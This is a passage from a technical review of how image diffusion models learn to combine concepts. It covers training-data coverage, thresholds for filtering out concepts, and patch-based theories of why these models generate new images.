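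The training data therefore allowed both interpretations, and the initial weights influenced which one the model settled on. Once it has settled on the wrong one, more training on the same data may not help. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) uses a mathematical model of learning to make the related argument that if the training facts leave a relation undetermined, the model can't learn the missing combination until it is trained on a new fact.

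Incomplete captions can also make a model confuse concepts. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. They then asked for a blue triangle, which the model had never seen. It drew one correctly when no words had been hidden in training, but as they hid "red" more often, the triangle came out purple and eventually red. The researchers compare this with a large image generator that drew a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry". People seldom write "red strawberry" in a caption, so a model may learn that redness is part of being a strawberry.

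### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park and colleagues also investigated why a model learns some concepts before others. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue circles. They varied the "concept signal", their term for how much the picture changes when a concept's value changes. Making the red and blue more different strengthens the colour signal, and making the sizes more different strengthens the size signal.

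The models learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger. Asked for a "small blue circle", a model first drew something close to a small red circle if size had the stronger signal, or something closer to a large blue one if colour did. Later in training, its pictures shifted quite sharply towards the right combination. A weak colour signal might also explain why colour came last in the earlier experiment, although Park and colleagues didn't test this.

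They suspected that at this turn the model could already vary size and colour separately, even though ordinary requests still produced wrong pictures. To check, they tried two other ways of getting the saved copies to produce a small blue circle. In one, they added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as "blue", in the network's internal activity. In the other, they exaggerated the request, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

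In all five training runs, both methods began to work after about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary requests reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some runs and kept failing in others. The researchers call the model's ability a hidden capability while both methods work but ordinary requests still fail.

The same interventions failed on copies saved before the turn, so supplying the blueness can't produce the right picture unless the network has already learned something. In another test that supports their interpretation, the researchers took the component that processes the request from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies of the same model. In runs that eventually succeeded with ordinary requests, the earlier copies began to draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other two methods. This suggests that the later part of training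 mostly teaches the network to connect the request to an ability it already has.

A model can learn to combine concepts long before it does so in response to ordinary requests. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces, leaving out women wearing hats. From about 500,000 training steps onwards, they could get the model to produce such images by changing its internal activity, but it still didn't produce them from ordinary requests after 2 million steps.

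Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, found similar gaps using written captions such as "a red circle behind a blue triangle". They started with a balanced dataset of 54 combinations, with 1,000 pictures each, then damaged it by making some concepts scarce, omitting some from the captions, or always pairing two of them. Even minor damage made ordinary prompts much less reliable, but the researchers could often still get the right picture by steering, which means adding a list of numbers to the encoded prompt or to a layer inside the network while keeping the trained model fixed.

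Steering is weaker evidence of a hidden capability than Park's exaggerated requests, because the researchers find the steering numbers using pictures that show the target combination. The result shows that the fixed network can produce the combination, but some of the information about how to do so may come from those pictures. Steering also worked poorly for concepts missing from the training captions, so incomplete captions can affect more than the link between a prompt and an ability.

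### Progress that reverses

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) showed that performance on an unseen combination can improve, get worse and then improve again. The toy model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a network never loses an ability.

They replaced pictures with points and trained a network to return the same point it received. Each coordinate represents a concept, and its distance from zero represents the strength of that concept's signal. In one version, the training points cluster around (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the test is the unseen combination (1, 2).

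For a network with a single layer and very small initial weights, they derived the output for coordinate k at time t:

$$\text{output}_k(t)\approx\mu_k\bigl(1-e^{-a_k t}\bigr),\qquad a_k=\sigma_k^2+\frac{\mu_k^2}{s}$$

Here μₖ is the strength of the signal, σₖ is the spread of the training points along that coordinate, and s is the number of clusters. With two clusters and a spread of 0.05, a₁ is about 0.5 and a₂ about 2.0, so the network learns the second coordinate roughly four times as fast as the first. This matches Park's finding that models learn stronger signals first. It also predicts that more varied data speeds up learning.

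The output of a single-layer network moves steadily towards the right answer, (1, 2), but the output of a two-layer network can approach it, turn away and then return. This network has direct weights, which carry each coordinate to itself, and cross weights, which mix one coordinate into the other and should end up at zero. Early in training, both kinds grow. If the cross weights are positive, the mixing moves the output closer to (1, 2), although the network hasn't yet learned to handle the coordinates separately. The direct weight for the stronger concept then grows large enough to suppress the mixing, and the output moves back towards the training cluster at (0, 2). Finally, the direct weight for the weaker concept grows and the output approaches (1, 2) again.

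Yang and colleagues then trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles. As predicted, its error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again. Early improvement on an unseen combination therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the concepts separately, and a later rise in error doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

Some declines are lasting, however. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw between one and ten spheres. With 10,000 training images, accuracy peaked early and then fell, starting with the higher counts, even though the training error kept falling. The same happened to counting when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned pictures, although the model got better at spatial relations. These tests used counts that were in the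 training data, so they don't measure compositional generalisation directly. But they do show that developers can't rely on the training error to judge whether a model is still improving at a particular task.

Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also end with very different results. Sethi and colleagues trained models on a quarter of the possible pairs of colour and count, then tested them on unseen pairs. Across six runs, the models drew the right count 38% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. So a learning curve from one run is weak evidence of the order in which models generally learn to combine concepts.

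### From single shapes to faces and scenes

Okawa and colleagues repeated their experiment on 15,000 photographs from CelebA, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. Accuracy again rose for classes at distance 1 before it rose for the class at distance 2. But one of the classes at distance 1 improved before the training classes did. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of women in the data.

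The classifiers were also less reliable here, with accuracies of 96% for gender, 86% for smiling and 95% for hair colour. If their errors are independent, even perfect pictures would score only about 78% on all three. The result partially replicates the order, but does not precisely measure how well the model combined the properties.

Farid and colleagues tested other kinds of generator on shapes and faces. A diffusion model learned combinations that differed from the training data in one or two respects. MaskGIT, which fills in missing parts of an image from a fixed set of codes, struggled with both shapes and faces. The researchers changed one part of the design at a time and traced most of the gap between the two models to whether the model predicts continuous numbers or chooses from a fixed set. Choosing from a fixed set may not be a firm limit for large systems, since Infinity, which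 also predicts image tokens, does well on prompts with two coloured objects. But those prompts may not have been new to it.

Related work suggests that models also learn in stages on tasks more complex than simple shapes. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that diffusion models first learn rules that make small regions coherent, and later learn rules that connect larger ones. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), transformers (the type of network behind most language models) had to infer facts that were one to four steps of reasoning away from their training data. They reached half their final accuracy after 26,000, 50,000, 102,000 and 236,000 training steps respectively. Each extra step of reasoning roughly doubled the training time, whereas in Okawa's toy model, doubling the number of abilities adds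 only a fixed delay. Extra steps of reasoning may add more training time because each inference depends on earlier ones.

Scenes with several objects are a harder test of concept distance. Jeong and colleagues point out that the earlier diffusion experiments mostly used single objects whose properties varied continuously, which gives a model many closely related examples. In their own scenes, accuracy on unseen combinations fell as they held out more combinations from training. It fell least for the colours of two objects, more for colour combined with count, and most for colour combined with spatial position. Concept distance treats a change of colour and a change of position as one step each, so it can't predict this difference.

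## How many combinations must the training data cover?

The fewer combinations a generator trains on, the less likely it is to draw the missing ones correctly. Nobody can collect pictures of every combination, so developers need to know how many are enough. In small experiments, adding new combinations helps much more than adding pictures of the same ones. With enough variety, a model can draw all the missing combinations of two simple concepts. It does much worse with values outside the range it trained on.

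### Six skills and fixed rules

The most detailed evidence comes from the Visual Generative Lab, Sethi and colleagues' experiments on simple shapes. They cover six "skills": size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. The standard model has about 22 million parameters, compared with 12 billion for FLUX.1-dev.

Software marks the results, using fixed rules instead of a second neural network. To check the size of a circle, for example, the program measures the area A that it covers and works out the radius:

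$$r=\sqrt{A/\pi}$$

The circle passes if it overlaps almost completely with a correct one, which allows a radius error of about 5%. An object's centre must lie within 2 pixels of the requested position, an arrow must point within 5° of the requested angle, and a count must be exact. Every correct drawing the researchers tested for the main experiments passed these rules, which makes the scores more trustworthy than GenEval's automatic ones.

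### More combinations or more pictures?

With a fixed number of training pictures, a developer can cover more combinations only by using fewer pictures of each. Sethi and colleagues tested this trade-off with four shapes and eight colours, which form 32 combinations. They trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of them (25%, 50% or 75% coverage), using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures in total. With 15,000 pictures, a model trains on 1,875 pictures of each combination at 25% coverage, but only 625 at 75%.

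Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose with coverage, even though higher coverage meant fewer pictures of each training combination. Adding pictures at the same coverage did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 pictures and 75% coverage, the models got both the shape and the colour right in every held-out combination.

This is probably because a first picture of a green square gives the model new evidence that colour and shape can vary separately, while another picture of a red square repeats a pairing it has already been trained on.

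### A rule of thumb for shape and colour

In a second experiment, the researchers used four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours, with about 15,000 pictures each time. They looked at how many colours each shape appeared with in training. On average, this number is the coverage multiplied by the number of colours, so 50% coverage with eight colours gives four colours per shape.

| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Training combinations | Average colours per shape | Held-out accuracy (%) |
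|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 8 | 2 | 38 |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 16 | 2 | 42 |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 16 | 4 | 59 |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 16 | 4 | 90 |
| 8 × 8 | 50% | 32 | 4 | 100 |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 32 | 4 | 100 |
| Six other settings | 50–75% | 24–96 | 6–12 | 100 |

Accuracy is near 40% when each shape appears in two colours in the training data, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. The percentage of combinations covered predicts accuracy less well than the number of colours per shape, since 25% was enough for eight shapes and sixteen colours but far too little for four shapes and eight colours.

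The rule is only approximate. Five of the twelve settings have only one training run, including the 100% result for eight shapes and sixteen colours at 25% coverage. Where there were three runs, the results sometimes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the first row. The total number of training combinations predicts accuracy about as well as the number of colours per shape, and twelve settings are too few to tell which matters more.

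The number of combinations held out seems to matter more than which ones they are. The researchers trained models on five random selections of combinations of four shapes and eight colours, each with 50% coverage. Four models reached 100% and the other reached 87.5%.

### Other pairs of skills

Sethi and colleagues also tested other pairs of skills. The table gives the weaker skill's accuracy on held-out combinations for six of these pairs, averaged over six runs.

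| Pair | Skill measured | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | Size | 46 | 96 | 100 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13 | 55 | 100 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6 | 74 | 100 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38 | 38 | 97 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26 | 51 | 72 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13 | 14 | 10 |

Most pairs improve greatly with coverage. Unlike in the experiment with a fixed number of pictures, the total number of pictures in these tests grew with the number of combinations, so the gains can't be attributed to coverage alone.

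Many of the size and shape errors were near misses. At 75% coverage, two thirds of the wrong sizes were triangles about 8% too large, just outside the tolerance. A "radius" of 12 pixels gives a triangle a different area from a circle, so the model has to learn what the number means for each shape.

Shape and count is the only pair in which neither skill improved with coverage. At 75% coverage, the models got the shape right 10% of the time and the count right 46%. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects merged into one blob. The objects were about 10 pixels wide with centres 12.5 pixels apart, so a small error was enough to join them. The models may have had more trouble keeping the objects apart than choosing the right shape, although they drew their training combinations perfectly.

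This exception is also a weak test of coverage. The pair has only 12 training combinations to choose from, and the researchers had to add some so that every value appeared at least once. This raised actual coverage from 25% to 50% in one case and from 50% to 58% in the other, so the lowest and highest settings were much closer together than the table suggests.

### Values outside the training range

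These models are much better at combining familiar values than at producing values beyond those they trained on. Sethi and colleagues trained separate models on single skills and compared interpolation with extrapolation. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| Skill | Training range | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8 | 51.5 ± 7.5 |
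| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre, horizontally and vertically | 97.4 | 29.7 ± 16.8 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100 | 68.0 ± 28.9 |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | – | 52.5 ± 34.5 |

The extrapolation scores depend on how far outside the training range the researchers tested. The largest radius, 30 pixels, was above the range by two thirds of the range's width, while no angle was outside its range by more than a sixth of the width. Up to a sixth of the width outside the range, the models also got every size right. All runs could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels, and all failed from 27 pixels upwards. The limit also changed with the training data. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels failed above 18, while one trained on 11 to 26 still succeeded at 32.

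Rotation gave very different results from one run to the next. Ten models learned from the same pictures and differed only in their random starting point. Four had average errors below 2° outside the training range, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 40°. All ten were almost perfect within the range, so a developer could not have identified the good ones without testing them outside it.

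Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference to extrapolation for any skill. A model with about 306 million parameters did better on average at position and count, but not at size or rotation. Changing the type of network had mixed effects too, raising count to 79.6% in one case while lowering rotation to 11.2%.

In another test, more relevant to text-to-image systems, the researchers replaced the numbers that normally specify a size or angle with sentences encoded by CLIP. The models still drew their training values perfectly, but their success at interpolating between those values fell from 96.8% to 13.3% for size and from 100% to 60.9% for rotation. The researchers trained only one model per skill this way, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop suggests that a model can fill gaps between values only if its input shows which values are close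 together, as numbers do directly and encoded sentences may not.

### When one bad value spoils the others

Requesting a value outside the training range can also affect the rest of the picture. One model learned size, position, shape and colour together, at 75% coverage. The table gives its accuracy on each skill when the requested size or position was out of range.

| Request | Size (%) | Position (%) | Shape (%) | Colour (%) |
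|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in range | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Size out of range | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position out of range | 80 | 0 | 32 | 100 |

When the requested size was outside the training range, only size accuracy suffered. But when the requested position was 7 pixels beyond the edge of the training area, the model failed to put the object there and usually drew the wrong shape too. About two thirds of these objects were so malformed that they matched no shape on the list. In a model trained only on position and size, the same kind of request reduced size accuracy from nearly 100% to 8.9%. Sethi and colleagues found no such effect on colour.

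This coupling makes failures harder to diagnose. A model that draws a badly formed triangle near the edge of a picture may still be able to draw triangles properly, and even to combine them with other positions.

### The same skills in large generators

Sethi and colleagues gave similar prompts to eight pre-trained text-to-image generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein. Each prompt specified either the number, position or size of red circles on a white background, or one of eight directions for an arrow.

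Of the eight models, FLUX.2 klein did best overall. It put the circle in the right one of nine areas 89% of the time, pointed the arrow the right way 74% of the time, and drew the right number of circles, from one to ten, 58% of the time. None of the models did better than chance on size. When the requested diameter rose from 10% to 90% of the picture's width, the circles grew by at most about 6% of the width.

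These results show that a generator capable of realistic scenes can still lack control over a basic property such as an object's width. They can't show whether the generators interpolate or extrapolate, because the generators' training data is unknown. Captions probably rarely give an object's width as a percentage of the picture, so the models may not have learned what such a request means.

### Learning a concept and combining concepts

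A generator that fails to draw seven red spheres may never have learned to draw seven of anything, or it may have learned both "seven" and "red" without being able to combine them. Jeong and colleagues tested these two possibilities separately, using computer-rendered scenes with up to ten objects.

To see how well models learned individual concepts, the researchers included every value in training and varied the number of pictures and how evenly the values appeared. Models learned the colours of two objects, or their relative positions, with more than 90% accuracy even when some values were much rarer than others. Counting was harder. With 2,000 pictures, the models were almost perfect because they had memorised the training set. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn to count from, and recovered with 100,000.

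Placing the objects in fixed areas of the picture greatly improved counting. Adding more objects also made the colour and position tasks harder, at least with 10,000 pictures. The researchers therefore blame counting errors more on crowded scenes than on rare numbers. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3 counts better for numbers that are common in LAION captions, but rarity may not fully explain this, because larger numbers are both rarer in captions and harder to draw.

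In the second test, accuracy fell as the researchers held out more combinations, as described in the previous section. They combined ten colours with ten values of another concept and removed up to 80 of the 100 combinations, while keeping every value equally common. Adding pictures raised accuracy on the missing combinations, which seems to contradict the finding that extra pictures of the same combinations don't help. The results probably differ because a flat coloured shape takes few pictures to learn, whereas these scenes vary in layout and contain several objects, so the models needed more examples of each concept before they could combine it with others. The extra pictures still did not make up for the missing combinations.

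The rule of six partners doesn't hold for these scenes. With half the combinations missing from the training data, each colour still appeared with five of the ten spatial relations, but when the models got unseen combinations wrong, they placed objects in many different wrong positions. Their counts were usually off by only one. When the researchers used more realistic objects and left certain pairs out of training, the models often drew only one object of the pair.

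### Does scale solve the problem?

*Scale leads to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) examines what happens with far more combinations than a small grid contains, using mathematical tasks instead of pictures. Each task combines a few modules from a larger set, much as a picture combines a few concepts. Choosing three modules out of 16 gives 560 possible combinations, and choosing six out of 32 gives 906,192. The researchers trained ordinary neural networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

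Accuracy on new tasks improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. As the number of possible tasks grew, near-perfect results required more training tasks, but a smaller fraction of the total. The researchers also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising each task separately would take exponentially more. The proof shows only that such a network exists, but the experiments suggest that ordinary training can find one.

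Scale helped only if every module appeared in the training tasks and no group of modules appeared only with one another. Otherwise, several rules would fit the training data equally well, and the data would not determine which one the network should use on a new task. Accuracy did not fall when a few modules were very common, but it did when some modules appeared only rarely.

The condition about separate groups may also explain part of the results for shape and colour. Four shapes and eight colours make 12 values, and linking them all takes at least 11 combinations, just as linking 12 towns takes at least 11 roads. The models trained on 8 of these combinations could not meet the condition, and they averaged 38%. Linking four shapes and sixteen colours takes at least 19 combinations, but the models had 16 and averaged 59%, far below the other settings with four colours per shape. Linking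 eight shapes and eight colours takes at least 15, and a random choice of 16 would rarely link them all. Every setting with at least five combinations more than the minimum averaged about 90% or more. Sethi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it is based on only twelve settings, but it accounts for the low score of 59% better than the number of colours per shape does.

Redhardt and colleagues have indirect evidence on image generators. They tested four, including FLUX.1-dev, on 27 types of prompt, such as an animal with food for eyes and a piece of clothing. The generators did better on the types for which a simple decoder could read the requested concepts from their internal activity. This fits the idea that successful models represent concepts separately, but it doesn't show how much data they needed to do so.

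### How often must a concept appear?

For large generators, researchers can usually measure only how common a concept is, not which combinations the model needed. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts in five public training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of them text-to-image generators. Performance followed the logarithm of a concept's frequency f:

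$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of examples therefore adds about the same amount to a model's score. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures raised the score by 5 points, the next 5 points would take another 90,000 pictures. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare compared with the size of the training sets, which puts many of them at the low-scoring end of this curve.

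The main results for image generation use aesthetic scores, which rate how attractive a picture is, so a beautiful picture of the wrong bird could score well. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for human ratings and for scores that compare the picture with the prompt, but their main result is stronger evidence about recognition models such as CLIP than about whether generators follow prompts. It is also a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder to draw for reasons other than their rarity.

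The study counts only single concepts. It shows that a generator needs many pictures of avocados and many of armchairs, but not whether it also needs pictures of avocado armchairs.

Later work on pairs mostly concerns recognition. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* used FLUX.1-dev to draw 200,000 pairs of concepts and asked CLIP to identify one concept in each picture. CLIP was 14 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that appeared together least often in its training captions, relative to how common each word was, than on those that appeared together most often. The correlation between this relative frequency and accuracy was 0.97. The effect also appeared, with a correlation of 0.75, when the researchers pasted small images of other objects into real photographs, so it probably wasn't only due to FLUX.1-dev drawing rare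 pairs less well. A larger CLIP model narrowed the accuracy gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

The researchers judged that FLUX.1-dev produced realistic pictures even for rare pairs. Image generators therefore don't necessarily share CLIP's weakness, although it can affect those that use CLIP to encode prompts.

For generation, *DOS* (2025) found that objects with different usual backgrounds appear together in captions less often than objects with similar backgrounds. Generators often get pairs with different backgrounds wrong, but the difference in backgrounds could itself make these pictures difficult. *RADIANCE* (2026), a method for drawing rare concepts, assumes that a common version of an object suppresses an unusual attribute, so that a request for a dolphin with thorns produces an ordinary dolphin. This assumption is plausible, but it is not a measurement. The closest direct evidence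 is Lovering and Pavlick's finding that Stable Diffusion 2.1 rarely drew a scene correctly when its subject, verb and object never appeared together in the model's training captions.

### How far the results agree

All of these studies suggest that a model needs enough examples of each concept before it can combine them. The controlled experiments all indicate that it also needs examples of each concept combined with a variety of others. Neither condition requires the training data to include every combination, or even a fixed percentage of them.

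The logarithmic trend is compatible with this. It describes how slowly performance improves as a single concept becomes more common, whereas the experiments with shapes and mathematical tasks show that a model can handle many combinations that are missing from its training data. The two effects can also reinforce each other, because a rare concept has fewer opportunities to appear with different concepts.

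Findings about scale are less consistent. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks combined modules better, while the larger model in the Visual Generative Lab did not consistently extrapolate better. These are different tests, since a larger network may learn to recombine known values without learning to go beyond them. Jeong and colleagues call poor performance on unseen combinations a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models, but their models had only about 90 million parameters. Their results are good evidence that spatial relations need more coverage than colours, but weaker evidence that larger models would fail in the same way.

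### Frequency thresholds and filtering

Developers sometimes want the opposite, a generator that cannot draw a certain concept. They can filter pictures of it out of the training data, but no filter catches every one in a collection of billions. Whether filtering works therefore depends on how many pictures a model needs to learn the concept.

Okawa and colleagues measured this with their small model that draws circles and triangles. They varied the number of large blue circles in the training data from 0 to 300, with all the other pictures red. The model quickly learned to change colour once it had about 10 blue examples. When they varied the number of large red triangles instead, it needed more examples to learn to change shape. In both cases, the model needed more examples to use the rare colour or shape in a new combination than to reproduce it in the combination from training.

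These results suggest that a filter may not have to be perfect, because a model may fail to learn a concept if the number of pictures showing it stays below a threshold. But the threshold differed even between two simple properties, and developers would have to know it in advance. Ten pictures is also a very low limit for a filter to meet in a large dataset.

The same concern applies to larger models. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a person's face or an artistic style. They compared generated pictures with training images for hundreds of people and styles, and looked for the number of training images at which the resemblance suddenly improved. This threshold was between 200 and 600, depending on the model and the subject. In a training set of 2.3 billion pictures,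 600 images are about one in four million.

The estimate assumes that all faces, or all styles, are about equally easy to learn. Training separate models on different numbers of images would avoid this assumption, but it would cost an estimated 10 million dollars for a single concept with 100,000 available images, even with an efficient search that trains far fewer models than one for each possible number. The threshold may also be low because Stable Diffusion had already trained on many other faces and paintings, and only had to learn what was distinctive about one more. It is therefore weak evidence about how many images a model needs to learn a whole category, such as all faces.

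Compositional generalisation makes filtering training data harder still, because a model can generate a combination it has never seen from concepts it learned separately. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) concludes that imperfect filtering offers limited protection and that removing only the harmful combination is not enough.

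Removing the parts as well deprives the model of useful knowledge. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh et al., 2026) measured this on ImageNet by treating 131 classes of dogs and similar animals as allowed and the other 869 classes as forbidden. Two types of generator trained on everything drew recognisable forbidden objects 67% and 56% of the time. When trained only on the allowed classes, they did so at most 2% of the time, but their pictures of the allowed animals were less varied and slightly less likely to show the right animal. The models trained on everything had also learned about lighting, poses and backgrounds from the forbidden pictures.

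Sundara Rajan and colleagues therefore train on all the pictures but store knowledge of the forbidden objects in a separate part of the network, which they remove afterwards. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, they allowed 0 to 4 and forbade 5 to 9, and only the forbidden digits had thick strokes. After they removed that part, the model no longer drew 5 to 9, but it could draw 0 to 4 with thick strokes, a combination missing from its training data.

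## Why does a diffusion model produce anything new at all?

A diffusion model trains only on noisy versions of its training images, and nothing in its training objective rewards a new picture. A model that met the objective perfectly could only return training images. Real networks can produce new pictures because they fall short of the objective, but they have to do so in a useful way, since a network that simply failed would produce noise.

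### The ideal score

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out why a perfect model copies. After t steps of added noise, a training image xᵢ turns into

$$x=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ measures how much of the image is left. It is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far, and it falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. The noisy versions of one training image form a cloud around a faded copy of it, so a training set of N images gives N overlapping clouds. The ideal score is the gradient of the logarithm of their combined density:

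$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i(x)\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i-x\bigr)$$

$$W_i(x)=\frac{e^{-d_i^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-d_j^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}},\qquad d_i=\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert$$

The bracket in the first line is an arrow from the current image x to the faded copy of training image i. The weight Wᵢ is the probability that x started out as that training image. It increases as the distance dᵢ between x and the faded copy decreases, and the weights add up to 1. The ideal score therefore pulls x towards all the training images at once, in proportion to their weights, and the factor in front strengthens the pull as the noise disappears.

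Suppose the training set contains two single-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (+1), and generation starts from a value of 0.2. The table shows how the pixel changes in the version of the process that adds no fresh noise.

| Image remaining (ᾱ) | Pixel value | Weight of white | Weight of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
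| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the fourth row, the faded copies are at +0.89 and −0.89, so the score is

$$\frac{1}{0.2}\bigl[0.98\,(0.89-0.45)+0.02\,(-0.89-0.45)\bigr]\approx 2$$

which is a strong pull towards white. At first the two pulls nearly cancel out. But as the pixel gets closer to white, the weight of white increases, which pulls the pixel closer still. A start at −0.2 would end at black in the same way, and only a start at exactly 0 would end at grey.

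The same feedback applies to real photographs, where x is a list of thousands of pixel values. Photographs are so far apart in this space that one of them takes over early in the process. Collecting more images is impractical because the number needed to avoid copying would grow exponentially with the number of pixel values, as Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*.

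*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) reports that at low noise levels the ideal score led to a training image nearly 100% of the time, whereas a trained network hardly ever reproduced one. At these levels, the noisy pictures used in training all lie very close to training images. The training objective therefore doesn't constrain the network's output for pictures farther away, and that output depends on the kinds of function the network tends to learn.

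### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli identify two such tendencies in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first is locality, meaning that each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it. The second is equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

They worked out the best score that a network with these limits could compute. It has the same form as the ideal score, but it compares patches instead of whole images. For the pixel at position u, it is

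$$s_t(x)_u=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{p}W_p\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,p_0-x_u\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every patch p in every training image, and p₀ is the centre pixel of p. The weight Wₚ depends on how closely p matches the neighbourhood of u. Two distant pixels have different neighbourhoods, so the score can pull them towards different training images.

| Limits on the network | What the best possible score generates |
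|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality only | Mosaics in which each patch comes from the same position in some training image |
| Both | Mosaics in which patches can come from any position |

A finished mosaic must be locally consistent: every pixel equals the centre of the training patch most similar to its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one all-black and one all-white image and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. With the ideal score, a model can generate only those two images. With the local score, it can also generate any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. A lone black pixel on white breaks this rule, but vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it. On a canvas 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up, nearly 5 million such striped patterns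 are possible.

### How well the theory predicts real pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two types of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, using four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothes, CelebA faces, and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the results. The formula needs no training, but they had to set its patch size at each stage to match the trained networks. The patches start large and shrink as the image forms.

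They measured the agreement by r², which is 1 when the predicted pixel values match the network's exactly. The paper's abstract gives medians of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each collection, and the detailed results for individual networks range from 0.89 to 0.96. This is strong evidence because the formula had to predict particular new pictures, not just their general style. The ideal score's predictions were far worse.

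The theory also explains a familiar fault of image generators. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. In the late stages, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture turns into a trouser leg no longer depends on how many legs there are elsewhere.

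The match is weaker for networks with self-attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence each region. For a U-Net of this kind trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77 over 100 pictures, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, for example by separating it from the background. Kamb and Ganguli have no theory of how attention does this.

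Current text-to-image generators are even further from these tests. They rely heavily on attention, and many work on compressed images. The formula also has no term for a prompt.

### Where the locality comes from

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that locality comes from the images rather than the network's design. In a photograph, a pixel's neighbours usually reveal much more about it than distant pixels do, so any good method of removing noise will rely mostly on the neighbourhood. This challenges the explanation of why networks are local, but not the claim that local scores produce mosaics. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also reproduced much of what networks do by combining denoisers that each work on part of the image.

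If the data causes locality, other kinds of network should show it too. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found it early in training in diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention. These are closer to the networks in current generators. Local scores predicted their pictures at that stage with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. The agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined, so a mosaic describes the fully trained networks less accurately.

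Hunt and colleagues also worked out when a local score copies. Let I be the mutual information between a noisy patch and the image it came from, which measures how much the patch reveals about that image. With N training images, the score copies when

$$I\ge\ln N$$

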